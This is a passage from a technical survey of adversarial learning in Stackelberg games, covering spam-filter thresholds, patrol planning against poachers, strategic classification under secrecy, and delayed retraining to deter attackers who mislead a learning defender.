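| 2 | 0.5 | Just below 1, flagged | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | Just below 0.5, gets through | 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | Just below 0.5, gets through | 0.50 | Just below 1, gets through | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.5 | Just below 1, flagged | 0.25 | Just below 0.5, gets through | 0.75 |
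| Average | | | 0.375 | | 0.875 |

Against an attacker who responds to the previous round's classifier, a defender who alternates the filter on and off has exactly half the average loss of the best fixed threshold. The attacker is cautious when the filter is off and bold when it is on. The defender loses 0.50 to attacks only in rounds when the filter is off, and 0.25 to false alarms only in rounds when it is on.

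The defender could do better still with a longer cycle. If it starts at θ = 1 and lowers the threshold by 0.02 each round until it reaches 0.82, the attacker aims just below a threshold that no longer applies, and the filter flags every attack on the way down. An attack gets through only when the defender returns the threshold to 1, causing a loss of 0.82. Including false alarms, the loss averages about 0.09 over the ten rounds. The earlier defender that kept tuning to the last attack it saw also lowered its threshold in steps, but it gained nothing because its attacker adapted at once.

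This good result depends mostly on an unrealistic attacker, which earns nothing in nine rounds out of ten and never looks for the reason. Once an attacker notices the ten-round cycle, the defender's average loss rises to 0.92, which is worse than the 0.875 for the simple alternation and much worse than 0.75.

Compared with the best fixed threshold, the simple alternation reduces the defender's loss by 0.375 in each round that it fools the attacker and increases it by 0.125 in each round after the attacker has adapted. The alternation is therefore better if it fools the attacker in more than a quarter of rounds. The defender also has to notice when the alternation stops working, and label delay makes this harder. If labels take 30 rounds to arrive, the defender loses an extra 3.75 before it finds out, so it needs ten successful rounds to break even.

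A longer memory doesn't necessarily protect the attacker. Suppose the attacker values each attack at its gain times its estimated chance of getting through. An attack just below 0.5 has always got through, so it is worth about 0.5. An attack just below 1 is worth about its estimated chance, which after many rounds is 1/(1 + w) if the last threshold was 1, and w/(1 + w) if it was 0.5. With w = 0.8 these are 0.56 and 0.44, so the attacker still aims high when the defender lowers the threshold and low when the defender raises it. The same happens for every w below 1, although the margin shrinks as w grows.

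An attacker that gives equal weight to only the last two classifiers avoids this trap. It always remembers one threshold of each kind, so its estimate never changes, and it values the high and low attacks equally, at 0.5. Whichever it chooses, the defender's loss averages 0.625. The defender could get the same average loss by choosing between the two thresholds with a coin toss. The randomised filter described earlier does better, with a loss of 0.49 even if the attacker knows the odds.

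### Planning patrols against poachers

*When Security Games Go Green* (Fang, Stone and Tambe, 2015) develops this idea for rangers and fisheries inspectors, whose opponents break the law often and put little effort into watching patrols before each attempt. In the opening example, a ranger guards one of two equally important areas each day, and all last year she chose between them at random. If she continues, she catches 50% of the snares. But the poachers revise their plans only every two weeks, based on the patrols they saw most recently, so she can spend the first half of January in the first area. The poachers still expect last year's pattern and split their snares evenly, so she catches half. They then notice the change and move all their snares to the second area, but she moves there too for the second half of the month and catches them all. Over the month she catches 75%.

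The full model, which Fang and colleagues call a green security game, has several guards and a larger number of targets. In each round, which lasts perhaps a month, the defender chooses the probability that a guard will cover each target on any given day. The attackers respond to a weighted average of the current probabilities and those of the last Γ rounds. The weights, α₀ for the current round, α₁ for the one before, and so on, add up to 1. If α₀ = 1, the attackers know the current strategy and the model is an ordinary Stackelberg game played repeatedly. If α₀ = 0 and Γ = 1, they respond only to the previous round's patrols, like the attacker that copies last round's threshold.

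These attackers also don't always choose the best target, but they are more likely to choose a target if its reward is high and they expect its coverage to be low. This makes planning harder for the defender, because its payoff is no longer convex and finding the optimal schedule for many rounds takes a lot of computation.

Fang and colleagues therefore propose two shortcuts. The first, PlanAhead-M, computes the best strategies for the next M rounds as if the game ended after them, uses only the strategy for the first of those rounds, and repeats the calculation in the next round. With M = 1, the defender ignores later rounds.

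Looking two rounds ahead usually helps, but it can make the defender postpone its best move forever. Suppose a defender can guard one of two areas each round, and a poacher always goes to the area that was unguarded last round. An attack on the first area is worth 2 to the defender if it is guarded and 1 if not. An attack on the second is worth 100 if it is guarded and 3 if not. The poacher is about to go to the second area. Guarding the first area now and the second next round yields 3 + 100, while guarding the second now and the first next round yields 100 + 2. The defender therefore guards the first area, then faces the same choice every round and keeps waiting. It averages about 3 per round, when alternating between the areas would average 51. Giving future rounds less weight solves the problem in this case.

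The second shortcut, FixedSequence-M, finds the best cycle of M strategies and repeats it. Fang and colleagues prove that over 100 rounds against attackers who remember only the previous round, some cycle of length 2 achieves at least 48% of the best possible payoff, and some cycle of length 4 at least 69%, on a normalised scale. A short cycle is also easier to explain to guards, and the computer has to solve the planning problem only once.

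In simulations with up to 100 attackers, 10 targets and 4 guards, both methods did significantly better than repeating the best single strategy or planning for the current round alone. The advantage was large when α₀ was below 0.5 and disappeared when the attackers knew the current strategy. Against attackers that averaged the last two rounds, a cycle of length 2 gained almost nothing, as in the threshold example, but longer cycles still helped. Fang and colleagues also tested defenders that misjudged the length of the attackers' memory. Planning for a memory of three rounds still worked well if the true length was one or two, but attackers with a memory of four could exploit the plan. A defender that is unsure of the length should therefore overestimate it.

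The defender also has to learn how the attackers choose targets. Finding the most likely explanation for each snare separately can give absurd results, since a single snare in the more heavily guarded area best fits a poacher who prefers to be caught. Fang and colleagues instead start with a range of plausible poacher types and update the probability of each as snares are found. In simulations, this worked almost as well as knowing the true parameters. But the simulated poachers followed the model's own formula, so these tests can't show how soon a real poacher would notice a repeating schedule.

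### Attackers who see a sample

A poacher may also know too little about the defender's strategy because he has watched for only a few days. In *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) study attackers who observe samples from a defender's randomised strategy. They prove that in zero-sum security games, a defender who plans for perfectly informed attackers does almost as well as possible against attackers who make a reasonable number of observations. They conclude that defenders may not need to model limited surveillance explicitly in some realistic situations.

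The ranger's two areas show why there may be little to gain. Suppose she guards the first area with probability p each day, and a poacher watches for one day, then sets his snares in the area she didn't visit. With probability p he sees her in the first area and attacks the second, where she catches him with probability 1 − p. With probability 1 − p he sees her in the second and attacks the first, where she catches him with probability p. Her overall chance of catching him is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. She would also choose p = 0.5 against a poacher who knew p exactly, so she can't gain by favouring one area even when the poacher has watched for only one day.

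This is consistent with the gains from planning ahead. A poacher's estimate of a fixed strategy improves with each day he watches, but if the ranger changes her strategy each month, he can watch every day of March and still be wrong about April. A defender who wants to benefit from an attacker's ignorance should probably look for cases where the attacker's knowledge is out of date before looking for cases where the attacker has few observations.

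### How hiding the classifier can backfire

Shao and colleagues reach a result much less favourable to secrecy. In their model, a new applicant arrives each round with original features and a true label, acceptable or not. The applicant alters the features in the hope of being accepted. The defender sees only the altered features, makes its decision and then learns the true label. Each wrong acceptance or rejection counts as one mistake. The defender starts with a set of candidate classifiers, one of which would make no mistakes if applicants responded to it correctly, but the defender doesn't know which. Because that classifier would make no mistakes, the defender's total number of mistakes equals its Stackelberg regret.

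A manipulation graph describes which disguises are possible. Each point is a possible set of features, and an arrow from one point to another means that an applicant with the first set can pass for one with the second. The number k_out is the largest number of disguises available to any one applicant, and k_in is the largest number of original feature sets that can be disguised as the same one. In spam, k_in would be high if many different scams could pass for the same delivery notice.

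Earlier work on this model breaks ties by assuming that an applicant keeps its original features if the classifier would reject every disguise it could use. This small assumption gives the defender a lot of information, because the defender sees the original features of everyone it rejects.

Suppose three inputs, A, B and C, can each pass for a fourth, D, and exactly one of the three deserves acceptance. The defender rejects everything, and the deserving applicant arrives. The defender makes one mistake whether or not the applicant moves. It learns which input deserves acceptance if the applicant stays where it is, but learns nothing about this if the applicant arbitrarily moves to D. Shao and colleagues use this idea to build a larger graph, in which the right classifier accepts one leaf out of k_in × k_out. Rejecting everything leads to mistakes that carry no information, and so does accepting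 any point that several inputs can pass for. The defender has to try the leaves one at a time, and each mistake eliminates only one.

When the current classifier is hidden, an applicant may rationally switch from its own features to D, even though the classifier would reject both, if it thinks, based on earlier classifiers, that D has a slightly better chance. To the defender, this applicant looks just like one that knows the current classifier and breaks ties in the way least helpful to the defender.

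The factor 1/(1 − w) comes from a different construction, in which applicants can pass for either "left" or "right". The defender has long accepted left, then learns from one mistake that it should accept right. If applicants can see the current classifier, the defender switches and makes no more mistakes. If they rely on the weighted average, they keep choosing left until the new classifier outweighs the old ones. This takes 7 rounds with w = 0.9 and 69 with w = 0.99, and the defender can make a mistake in every one of them. The full proof repeats this choice many times, so that the defender doesn't know in advance where it will have to switch.

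The table compares the resulting bounds up to constant factors. Here, d is the Littlestone dimension of the candidate classifiers, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when nobody uses a disguise.

| What applicants know | Defender's mistakes in the worst case |
| --- | --- |
| The current classifier, and they stay put if no disguise works | k_out · d |
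| The current classifier, but they may move even if no disguise works | k_in · k_out · d, up to a logarithmic factor |
| A weighted average of past classifiers | At least d/(1 − w) in some cases and k_in · k_out · d in others; at most k_in · k_out · d/(1 − w), up to a logarithmic factor |

If the set of candidates is small, a cautious defender can avoid the factor 1/(1 − w). It accepts any input that at least one remaining candidate would accept, and drops candidates only after wrongly accepting an input. It then makes at most twice as many mistakes as there are candidates.

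For larger sets, Shao and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps each classifier in use until it has made a certain number of mistakes, 12 if w = 0.9, and learns only from the last of these. By then the older classifiers account for at most a third of the applicants' estimate, so the applicants respond to the current classifier, apart from ties. The defender in the threshold example instead changes its classifier every round, so that the attacker is always responding to an earlier one.

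### Why the two results differ

The alternating defender has nothing left to learn because it already knows how the attacker chooses x, how much damage each attack does and how many false alarms each threshold causes. A learning defender has to rely on its followers' behaviour, which is poor evidence when they are confused. The same lag that can help the alternating defender can therefore make learning harder for a defender that doesn't know the attacker's rule.

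The theorem is also about the worst case. An adversary chooses which applicants arrive and, because the defender's algorithm is deterministic, can simulate it to learn every classifier in advance. Ordinary spammers don't coordinate like this. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a defender that randomises would do as badly, and whether the factors 1/(1 − w) and k_in can both apply in full at once. But applicants can learn in more troublesome ways than the weighted average. If they use multiplicative weights, a common learning rule that favours whatever has worked but still occasionally tries alternatives, the defender's mistakes can grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, even with only two candidate classifiers.

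Perhaps the most important difference between the two examples is who can be misled when the defender changes its classifier. When the defender switches from left to right, it wrongly rejects applicants it wanted to accept, who would have chosen right if they had known about the switch. In the threshold example, legitimate senders never adapt to the filter, so only the attacker can be misled. A real mail provider is between these cases, because the sender of an honest newsletter may also reword it to get past the filter.

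### The price of opacity

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* measures how secrecy affects the defender's error rate once the defender has finished learning. The defender deploys a classifier that would be robust if everyone knew it, but keeps it secret, so applicants estimate it from examples of past decisions. The "price of opacity" is the defender's error rate under secrecy minus its error rate with the same classifier made public, so a positive value means that publishing the classifier would have reduced errors.

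Even a small error in applicants' estimate of the cutoff can cause many wrongful rejections. Take the earlier example, in which a published cutoff of 52 correctly separates people who score 50 or more from the rest, and suppose nobody will raise their score by more than 2. If applicants believe the cutoff is 51.9, everyone between 50 and 52 falls short, because they either stop at 51.9 or think they are already safe. If they believe it is 52.1, only those between 50 and 50.1 fall short, because they think the cutoff is out of reach and give up. Both estimates are off by 0.1, but the low one affects a range of scores twenty times as wide, because people who game a classifier do only as much as they think they need to.

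The paper calls the people whose verdict changes under secrecy the enlargement set. It proves that the price of opacity is positive whenever this set's share of the population is more than twice the public classifier's error rate. Secrecy can correct only mistakes that the public classifier would have made, so the corrected part of the set is no larger than that error rate. The rest of the set must then be larger than the error rate, so secrecy creates more mistakes than it corrects.

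In a simulation with normally distributed scores, secrecy raised the classifier's error rate by about 0.5 when each applicant had seen only a few decisions. The increase levelled off at about 0.3 from around 100 decisions, even though applicants' estimates of the classifier were nearly perfect by then. The paper also used 20,222 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper and simulated how applicants would change them. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, the secret classifier rejected roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom a public one would have accepted. Applicants with few contacts on the platform would have fewer decisions to learn from, so secrecy would hurt them most.

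These results are a reason against secrecy in lending, but the same proofs support it in spam filtering. The paper shows that everyone in the enlargement set would pass a public classifier but fails a secret one. If they are all attackers, every verdict that secrecy changes becomes correct, so the price of opacity is never positive. The paper also notes that the price can be negative, and that a defender can learn a good secret classifier if it knows how applicants will respond to it. As in the alternating example, secrecy is much safer for a defender that can predict its followers' mistaken beliefs.

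### Telling followers part of the truth

A defender can also partly reveal its classifier. In Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues' *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), applicants start with a shared belief about how likely each possible classifier is. The defender announces a set of classifiers that must include the real one, as when a company tells job candidates that the interview will cover lists and binary trees. Applicants rule out every classifier outside the set, keep the relative odds of the remaining classifiers, and weigh their chance of acceptance against the effort of changing their features.

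In one of the paper's examples, applicants' initial scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and those who start at 1.9 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score reduces the applicant's payoff by the size of the increase. If the defender publishes its threshold, its best choice is 2. Applicants who start at 1 or above then raise their scores to 2, so the defender accepts the unqualified applicants between 1 and 1.9 and classifies only 55% of all applicants correctly.

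Now suppose the threshold is still 2, but applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Unqualified applicants would have to move another 0.2 to get from 1.8 to 2, which would raise their chance of acceptance by only 0.1, so they stop at 1.8 or stay where they are, and fail. Qualified applicants start within 0.1 of 2, so the last step is worth it for them, and every verdict is correct. The defender achieves this by announcing that the threshold is either 1.8 or 2, which is true but adds nothing to what applicants already believed.

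With a small change to the example, a partial announcement gives higher accuracy than silence. Suppose applicants also think there is a 50% chance that the defender accepts everybody, and the odds between 1.8 and 2 remain nine to one. Reaching 2 now adds only 0.05 to the chance of acceptance, so qualified applicants below 1.95 no longer try to reach it, and accuracy under silence falls to 97.5%. Announcing that the threshold is either 1.8 or 2 restores accuracy to 100%, whereas announcing the exact threshold would reduce it to 55%.

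This depends on the defender knowing what applicants believe, and on those beliefs being wrong in a way that helps the defender. Cohen and colleagues prove that, even when the defender knows the beliefs, choosing the best announcement is NP-hard if the beliefs can take any form. The problem has an explicit solution if applicants consider every threshold in some range equally likely. Finding an applicant's best response to n possible classifiers can also take a number of steps that grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ, even if inputs have only two features. But an attacker facing a few simple linear classifiers can easily find the best response by checking every region between their boundaries.

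## Attackers who mislead the retraining on purpose

A myopic attacker takes the best result it can get today. But the defender learns from what the attacker does, so a forward-looking attacker, one that expects to come back, may deliberately attack badly today if that makes a later classifier weaker.

Suppose the defender in the threshold example uses θ = 0.5 but wants to spare legitimate users when nobody is attacking. After any round without an attack, it switches the filter off (θ = 1) for three rounds. An attacker that attacks in every round gains 0.5 each time. If it sits out one round, it gives up 0.5 now and gains an extra 0.5 in each of the next three rounds. Pausing is worthwhile if γ + γ² + γ³ > 1, which holds when the discount factor γ is above about 0.54. Pausing once every four rounds raises the defender's average loss from 0.75 to 0.81.

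The trick stops working if the defender reacts slowly enough. If the filter switches off ten rounds after the quiet round instead of in the next one, an attacker with γ = 0.9 gives the three good rounds weights of 0.35, 0.31 and 0.28. These add up to slightly less than 1, so the attacker loses more by pausing than it gains. If the filter switched off after nine rounds, the attacker would still gain slightly from the pause.

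### Making the attacker wait for its reward

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turn this idea into a general method. In their model, the defender doesn't know the attacker's payoffs and has to learn from its responses. Before the first round, the defender commits to an update policy, a rule that chooses the next classifier based on everything that has happened so far, and the attacker knows this rule. In each round, the attacker sees the current classifier and acts, and the defender sees the action. The attacker's payoff in each round is between 0 and 1, and the attacker weights a payoff k rounds ahead by γᵏ. The defender weights all rounds equally.

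The defender protects itself by ignoring recent events. Its classifier for round t depends only on rounds up to t − D, so an attack can first affect the classifier D rounds later. (By this count, a defender with D = 1 doesn't wait at all.)

The proof compares two plans. Suppose that in some round the attacker plans to play an action that earns it more than ε less than its best response would. If it plays the best response instead and then continues as planned, it immediately gains more than ε. The next D − 1 classifiers don't depend on this round, so they stay the same. After that, the change may hurt the attacker, but by at most 1 per round, and those rounds have weights γᴰ, γᴰ⁺¹ and so on, which add up to γᴰ/(1 − γ). If ε is at least as large as this sum, the attacker does better by switching, so a rational attacker always stays within ε of its best response.

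To find a sufficient delay, write Tᵧ = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of rounds the attacker cares about. The defender needs γᴰ·Tᵧ ≤ ε, or D ≥ ln(Tᵧ/ε)/ln(1/γ). Since ln(1/γ) is always at least 1 − γ, it is enough to set

D = ⌈Tᵧ ln(Tᵧ/ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 10 × ln 1,000, or 70 rounds. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 × ln 10,000, or 922 rounds.

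| Discount factor γ | Tᵧ | Shortest D for which γᴰ/(1 − γ) is below 1 | D for ε = 0.1 | D for ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 691 | 922 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6,905 | 9,211 | 11,513 |

The middle column matters because the theorem guarantees nothing when the delay is short. With γ = 0.9 and D = 20, the bound is about 1.2. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so no action can be 1.2 worse than the best one, and the theorem doesn't rule out any action. Ten rounds were enough in the filter example only because the defender's mistake lasted three rounds. The theorem also has to cover tricks that raise the attacker's payoff against every later classifier from 0 to 1.

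Once the delay is long enough to give some protection, increasing precision by dividing ε by ten adds only about 2.3 × Tᵧ rounds. Deterring a more patient attacker requires a much longer delay. The defender can't shorten the wait by measuring rounds in hours instead of days, because the attacker discounts less over an hour. If γ is 0.9 per day, it is about 0.996 per hour, and the delay given by the formula rises from 70 days to more than 95.

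A common reason for discounting is that the attacker may leave before the next round. The paper gives the probability of leaving in each round as γ, but it should be 1 − γ, since γ is the probability of staying in the model. An attacker with γ = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average, and its chance of lasting another 70 is about 1 in 1,600. A defender with D = 70 therefore learns almost entirely from attackers that have already left, and relies on their successors wanting the same things.

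### What the wait costs

The delay makes the attacker's behaviour nearly honest, but the defender still has to allow for the remaining error. In the paper's simplest case, a seller wants to learn how much a returning buyer would pay. If the buyer were myopic, the seller could offer the midpoint of the possible range and discard half the range after each answer. A forward-looking buyer may refuse a good price in the hope of a lower one. With a suitable delay, the buyer refuses only if this costs it at most ε, so a refusal at price p shows that the buyer values the item at less than p + ε. Haghtalab and colleagues set ε to a quarter of the remaining range, so each answer removes a quarter of the range instead of half.

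In a security game, a small error by the attacker can affect the defender's payoff much more than the attacker's. If two targets are almost equally attractive, the attacker can switch between them and give up less than ε in payoff, even if the defender would much rather lose one than the other. The paper's algorithm for these games, Clinch, keeps a lower limit on how much protection each target needs. It tries a plan near the middle of the remaining possibilities and observes which target the attacker chooses. The best plan that wastes no protection also leaves the attacker with the lowest possible payoff, so the chosen target must need at least as much protection as it just had. Clinch raises that target's limit accordingly, minus a margin proportional to ε. With n targets, it needs roughly n trials, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the best earlier method needed around n³ and relied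 on exact best responses.

The defender also needs to learn while it waits, so it can run D copies of its learning algorithm and give each copy every Dth round. With D = 70, the first copy handles rounds 1, 71, 141 and so on, much like the Monday threads that Fudenberg and colleagues used in repeated games. But each copy learns only from its own rounds, so the total regret can be up to D times as high.

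Batching is often more efficient. The defender chooses its classifiers for B rounds at once and looks at the results when the batch is over. This alone doesn't create enough delay, because an attack in the last round of one batch can affect the first round of the next. But if two copies of the algorithm handle alternate batches, every attack takes more than B rounds to have any effect, and the regret at most doubles.

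For security games, the paper gets an even better result by testing one new plan per batch and using the best plan found so far in the other rounds. That plan is poor at first, but its maximum shortfall halves at each stage of the search. The total loss from waiting therefore levels off instead of growing with the length of the game.

The next table shows how the bounds on Stackelberg regret depend on N, the total number of rounds. It leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors.

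| Game | Myopic follower | Forward-looking follower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security game with n targets | n log N | n(log N + Tᵧ) |
| Pricing, buyer's value fixed | log N with binary search | log N + Tᵧ |
| Pricing, buyer's value varies at random | √N | √N + Tᵧ |
| Strategic classification with d features | √d · N^(3/4) | Tᵧ^(1/4) · √d · N^(3/4) |

In the first three games, the attacker's patience adds a fixed amount to the regret, which matters less as the game goes on. In strategic classification it multiplies the regret, because the defender has to use D separate copies, each for N/D rounds. Their total regret is proportional to D · (N/D)^(3/4), which is D^(1/4) · N^(3/4). With D = 70, the multiplier D^(1/4) is about 2.9.

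That calculation is somewhat optimistic, since the classification algorithm needs a much smaller ε. Only the attackers change their features in this setting, and the defender can't see what the changes cost them. The defender therefore tries slightly different weights and uses the resulting loss to judge which direction is better. Small errors in the loss can badly distort this comparison. For a million rounds and ten features, with the paper's other constants set to 1, its formulas give an ε of 10⁻¹⁶ and a delay of 399 rounds at γ = 0.9.

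Haghtalab and colleagues leave open whether random delays or deliberate noise would protect the defender more efficiently. To derive their regret bounds, they also assume that the attacker's preferences are stable. If new kinds of attack keep appearing, a defender that ignores the last 400 rounds has no defence against the latest ones, so the need to wait conflicts with the need to retrain quickly.

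### Patient attackers and organised ones

The proof doesn't require the same attacker to return in every round. Haghtalab and colleagues note that the result also holds for many attackers, as long as all of them discount the future. Independent fraudsters may even be easier to handle than a single one, because a fraudster who sacrifices an attack to mislead the bank shares the benefit with competitors.

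A coordinated ring doesn't have this problem. If one member makes a decoy attack and 100 members benefit, the decoy's possible value is 100 times as high. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this raises the required delay from 70 rounds to 116. The ring's patience matters far more than its size. Suppose the bank has a 10% chance per day of closing each account, but the ring replaces closed accounts and has only a 0.1% chance per day of being broken up. The relevant discount factor is then 0.999, even for a ring that uses one account at a time, and the required delay is 11,513 days, or more than 31 years.

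A defender that misjudges the attacker's patience may have no guarantee. If it sets D = 70 for γ = 0.9 and the true value is 0.99, the bound on the attacker's sacrifice is about 49, far above the maximum payoff of 1. For security games and pricing, the paper gives a method that doesn't require guessing γ. The defender runs several copies of its algorithm with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Each copy keeps a set of plans consistent with the feedback it has received. If an attacker misleads the fast copies, their sets eventually conflict with those of the slow copies, which are harder to mislead. The defender then discards the fast copies' answers and uses a plan that appears in all the slower copies' sets. With this method, the defender's loss from the attacker's patience grows with log N, and the game still has to be long enough for one of the slow copies to finish learning.

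Another approach assumes a limit on the manipulation itself, however patient the attacker is. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) studies a leader that estimates a follower's private parameter while the follower distorts what the leader observes. The paper proves how much regret is unavoidable for a given manipulation budget. It also gives an example in which manipulation reduces the leader's regret by offsetting part of a bias in the leader's own estimates. An attacker may therefore help a badly designed learner by misleading it, although a defender could hardly count on this.

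### What both sides have to know

The delay deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. A fraudster who wrongly believes that the bank retrains every night may still waste attacks on decoys, which do the fraudster no good but spoil the bank's data. So the bank has a reason to publish its delay, even if it would rather keep its other defences secret. Attackers must also believe that the bank will stick to the delay. After a wave of fraud, the bank will badly want to use last week's data, and if attackers expect it to do so, decoys become worthwhile again.

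The attacker must also see the current classifier. An attacker with classifier lag responds to an old version, so its utility may be much more than ε below that of the best response to the current one, even though it isn't trying to mislead anybody.

The defender has to see what the attacker did, which takes time and sometimes never happens. Slow labels help the defender, because an attack can't influence the classifier before its label arrives. A bank whose labels take 30 days therefore needs to wait only another 40 to reach D = 70. (This fails if the fraudster can speed up the labels, perhaps by choosing victims who complain at once.) Missing labels are more dangerous, because an unreported fraud that counts as honest trains the classifier to accept others like it. A successful attack then also misleads the bank, and the fraudster gives up nothing to achieve this.

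### Decoys that cost nothing

The delay bound limits how much an attacker will sacrifice, so it doesn't prevent misleading behaviour that requires no sacrifice. In the filter example, the attacker has to choose between attacking and sitting out a round. A real spammer can often do both by sending spam from some accounts and harmless messages from others. If the harmless messages require almost no sacrifice, even a very long delay doesn't remove the incentive to send them.

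*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the only misleading signal is the number of attacks. A defender guards two targets, and each round brings either one attack or two. Two plans are worth considering. Plan A always guards the second target, while plan B guards the first a third of the time and the second the rest of the time. The defender's expected payoffs are as follows.

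| Plan | Round with one attack | Round with two attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Under plan B, an attacker with a single attack finds both targets equally attractive. The defender gets 0.58 only if the attacker then chooses the second. If it chose the first, the defender would get −0.08.

The defender uses whichever plan would have done best on average against all past rounds. This is plan A if more than 10/13 of those rounds had two attacks, and plan B if fewer did. An adversary that knows this can attack in cycles of 13 rounds, with one attack in rounds 2, 6 and 10 and two in all the others. The share of two-attack rounds then rises above 10/13 just before each single-attack round and falls below it just after. As a result, the defender uses plan A in all three single-attack rounds and plan B in nine of the ten two-attack rounds. It earns at most 4.5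 per cycle, while keeping to either plan throughout would have earned 6.75. This shortfall of at least 2.25 recurs in every cycle, however long the defender has been learning.

In the paper, the adversary chooses only the number of attacks, and the attackers are myopic. With the same payoffs, though, a forward-looking attacker would want to produce this cycle. Attacking the first target is worth 0.5 to the attacker and attacking the second is worth 1, but an attack on a guarded target is worth nothing. While plan A is in use, a second attack would certainly fail, so the attacker loses nothing by withholding it. The cycle earns the attacker about 8 per 13 rounds. If it always attacked both targets, the defender would settle on plan A and the attacker would earn only 6.5 over the same period. Making the defender respond later would lengthen the cycle, but it wouldn't deter the attacker, which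 would still lose nothing by withholding the second attack.

Chen and colleagues blame the defender's predictability, so they have the defender add random amounts to its counts before choosing a plan. Nobody can then be sure which plan it will choose near the tipping point. They prove that the expected regret grows no faster than √N, even if the defender sees only how many attacks hit each target. With full information after each round, the bound for this example is about 13.9√N, which falls below the exploited defender's loss after roughly 6,400 rounds. The guarantee requires the attacker to fix the number of attacks before the random draw, so it doesn't cover an attacker that sees the chosen plan before deciding whether to hold back. In this game the defender could have avoided being exploited by using plan B throughout, which earns at least 0.5 per round as long as the attacker breaks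 ties in the defender's favour.

Some learning rules are harder to exploit than others. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls a learner manipulable if, in some game, an opponent can keep earning more than it would by committing to its best fixed strategy and letting the learner respond. When the defender is the learner, the attacker is this opponent and takes the role of leader. According to the paper, vanishing swap regret prevents manipulation, but doing as well in the long run as the best single action isn't enough. Swap regret is how much the learner would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used it. The defender in the 13-round cycle would have gained a great deal by using plan B whenever it used plan A, and a rule with low swap regret would have corrected this. The result is for games of complete information, so it doesn't directly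 cover a defender that doesn't yet know what its attackers want.

### Learning from an attacker that never discounts

No delay satisfies the bound if γ = 1. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues object in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) that Haghtalab and colleagues get their result by assuming the follower discounts the future more than the leader does. Albert and colleagues study followers that value all rounds equally, know the leader's policy in advance and plan for the whole game.

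No pricing policy that responds to the buyer's behaviour can beat the best fixed price, a long-standing result known as the "No Learning Theorem". Suppose a buyer values an item at 8, 35 or 96, each equally likely, and the seller can charge any of these amounts. The best fixed price is 96, which earns 32 per round on average. If the seller started at 96 and dropped to 35 after a refusal, a buyer who values the item at 96 would refuse once and pay 35 from then on.

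Albert and colleagues show that pricing is unusual in this respect. One of their examples can be restated as a burglary. A burglar can open only one of two doors, and the guard doesn't know which. A break-in is worth 1 to the burglar if the guard is at the other door and 0.5 if she is at the same one. Trying the door that won't open is worth nothing. The guard earns 1 for being at the door the burglar tries. With a fixed strategy, she earns 0.5 per round on average.

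Suppose she instead guards the first door until somebody tries the second, and then guards the second for the rest of the game. A burglar who can open only the second door could hide this by trying the first, but he would earn nothing, whereas he still earns 0.5 per round once discovered. He may as well try the second door at once. The guard earns 0.5 on average in the first round and 1 in every round after that. She can learn from a perfectly patient opponent because he earns less by lying than by being found out.

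The paper's general condition is similar. When the defender plays its best fixed strategy, some group of attackers must respond in ways that no other attackers do, and the defender must want to treat that group differently. The defender can then keep the fixed strategy until the last round and change it only for attackers that have behaved like the group in every earlier round. Other attackers would have to imitate the group throughout the game for a single reward, which isn't worthwhile if the game is long enough. This takes response delay almost to its limit. The proof therefore guarantees the defender an improvement in only one round of N, though the gain can be much larger in particular games, as it is for the guard.

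In randomly generated games, the condition often holds. With five actions on each side, Albert and colleagues found that it held in 40 of 100 games with two types of follower, and in 71 of 100 with five types. When the follower had 15 actions, these counts rose to 73 and 98. But random payoffs make the two sides' interests unrelated, while a spammer and a mail provider want nearly opposite things. In the threshold filter, every attacker responds to θ = 0.5 by playing just below 0.5, so no group stands out and the condition fails, much as in the pricing game, where every buyer wants a lower price. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so its failure doesn't prove that learning would be useless against the filter's attackers.

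The defender also needs to know how common each type of attacker is, and it has to keep its promises. The guard can learn so quickly because the burglar knows exactly what she will do with the information. Albert and colleagues point out that if a leader can't commit, learning suffers from what economists call the ratchet effect. For example, a worker who expects a good month to raise the next month's target has a reason to hold back. Likewise, an attacker that expects every successful method to end up in the next training set has a reason to save its best methods for later.

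## How the speed of updates decides who leads

So far the defender has always been the leader, however often it retrained. That makes sense if the defender deliberately ignores the latest attacks, because the attacker then has plenty of time to study each classifier. But if a mail provider retrains its filter every two hours and spammers rewrite their emails once a week, it makes less sense to treat the provider as the leader. Zrnic and colleagues use an example like this to argue that the order of moves depends on which side updates faster.

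A spammer in this position gains little by tailoring an email to the current filter, because that filter will be replaced in two hours. The email's clicks over the week depend on the filters the provider trains in response to it. The spammer should therefore choose the email that will do best after the provider has reacted. The spammer now faces the leader's problem from the one-round game, with the provider as the follower.

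Some people already behave like this. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing drivers who log off together to create an apparent shortage, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and log on again.

### Epochs and learning on both sides

In their model, an epoch is the time between two updates of the slower side. The slower side moves once, then the faster side updates a fixed number of times. If spammers adapt weekly and the filter changes every two hours, each epoch has 84 filter updates. The defender can measure the attackers' fixed pace and choose to update faster or slower than they do.

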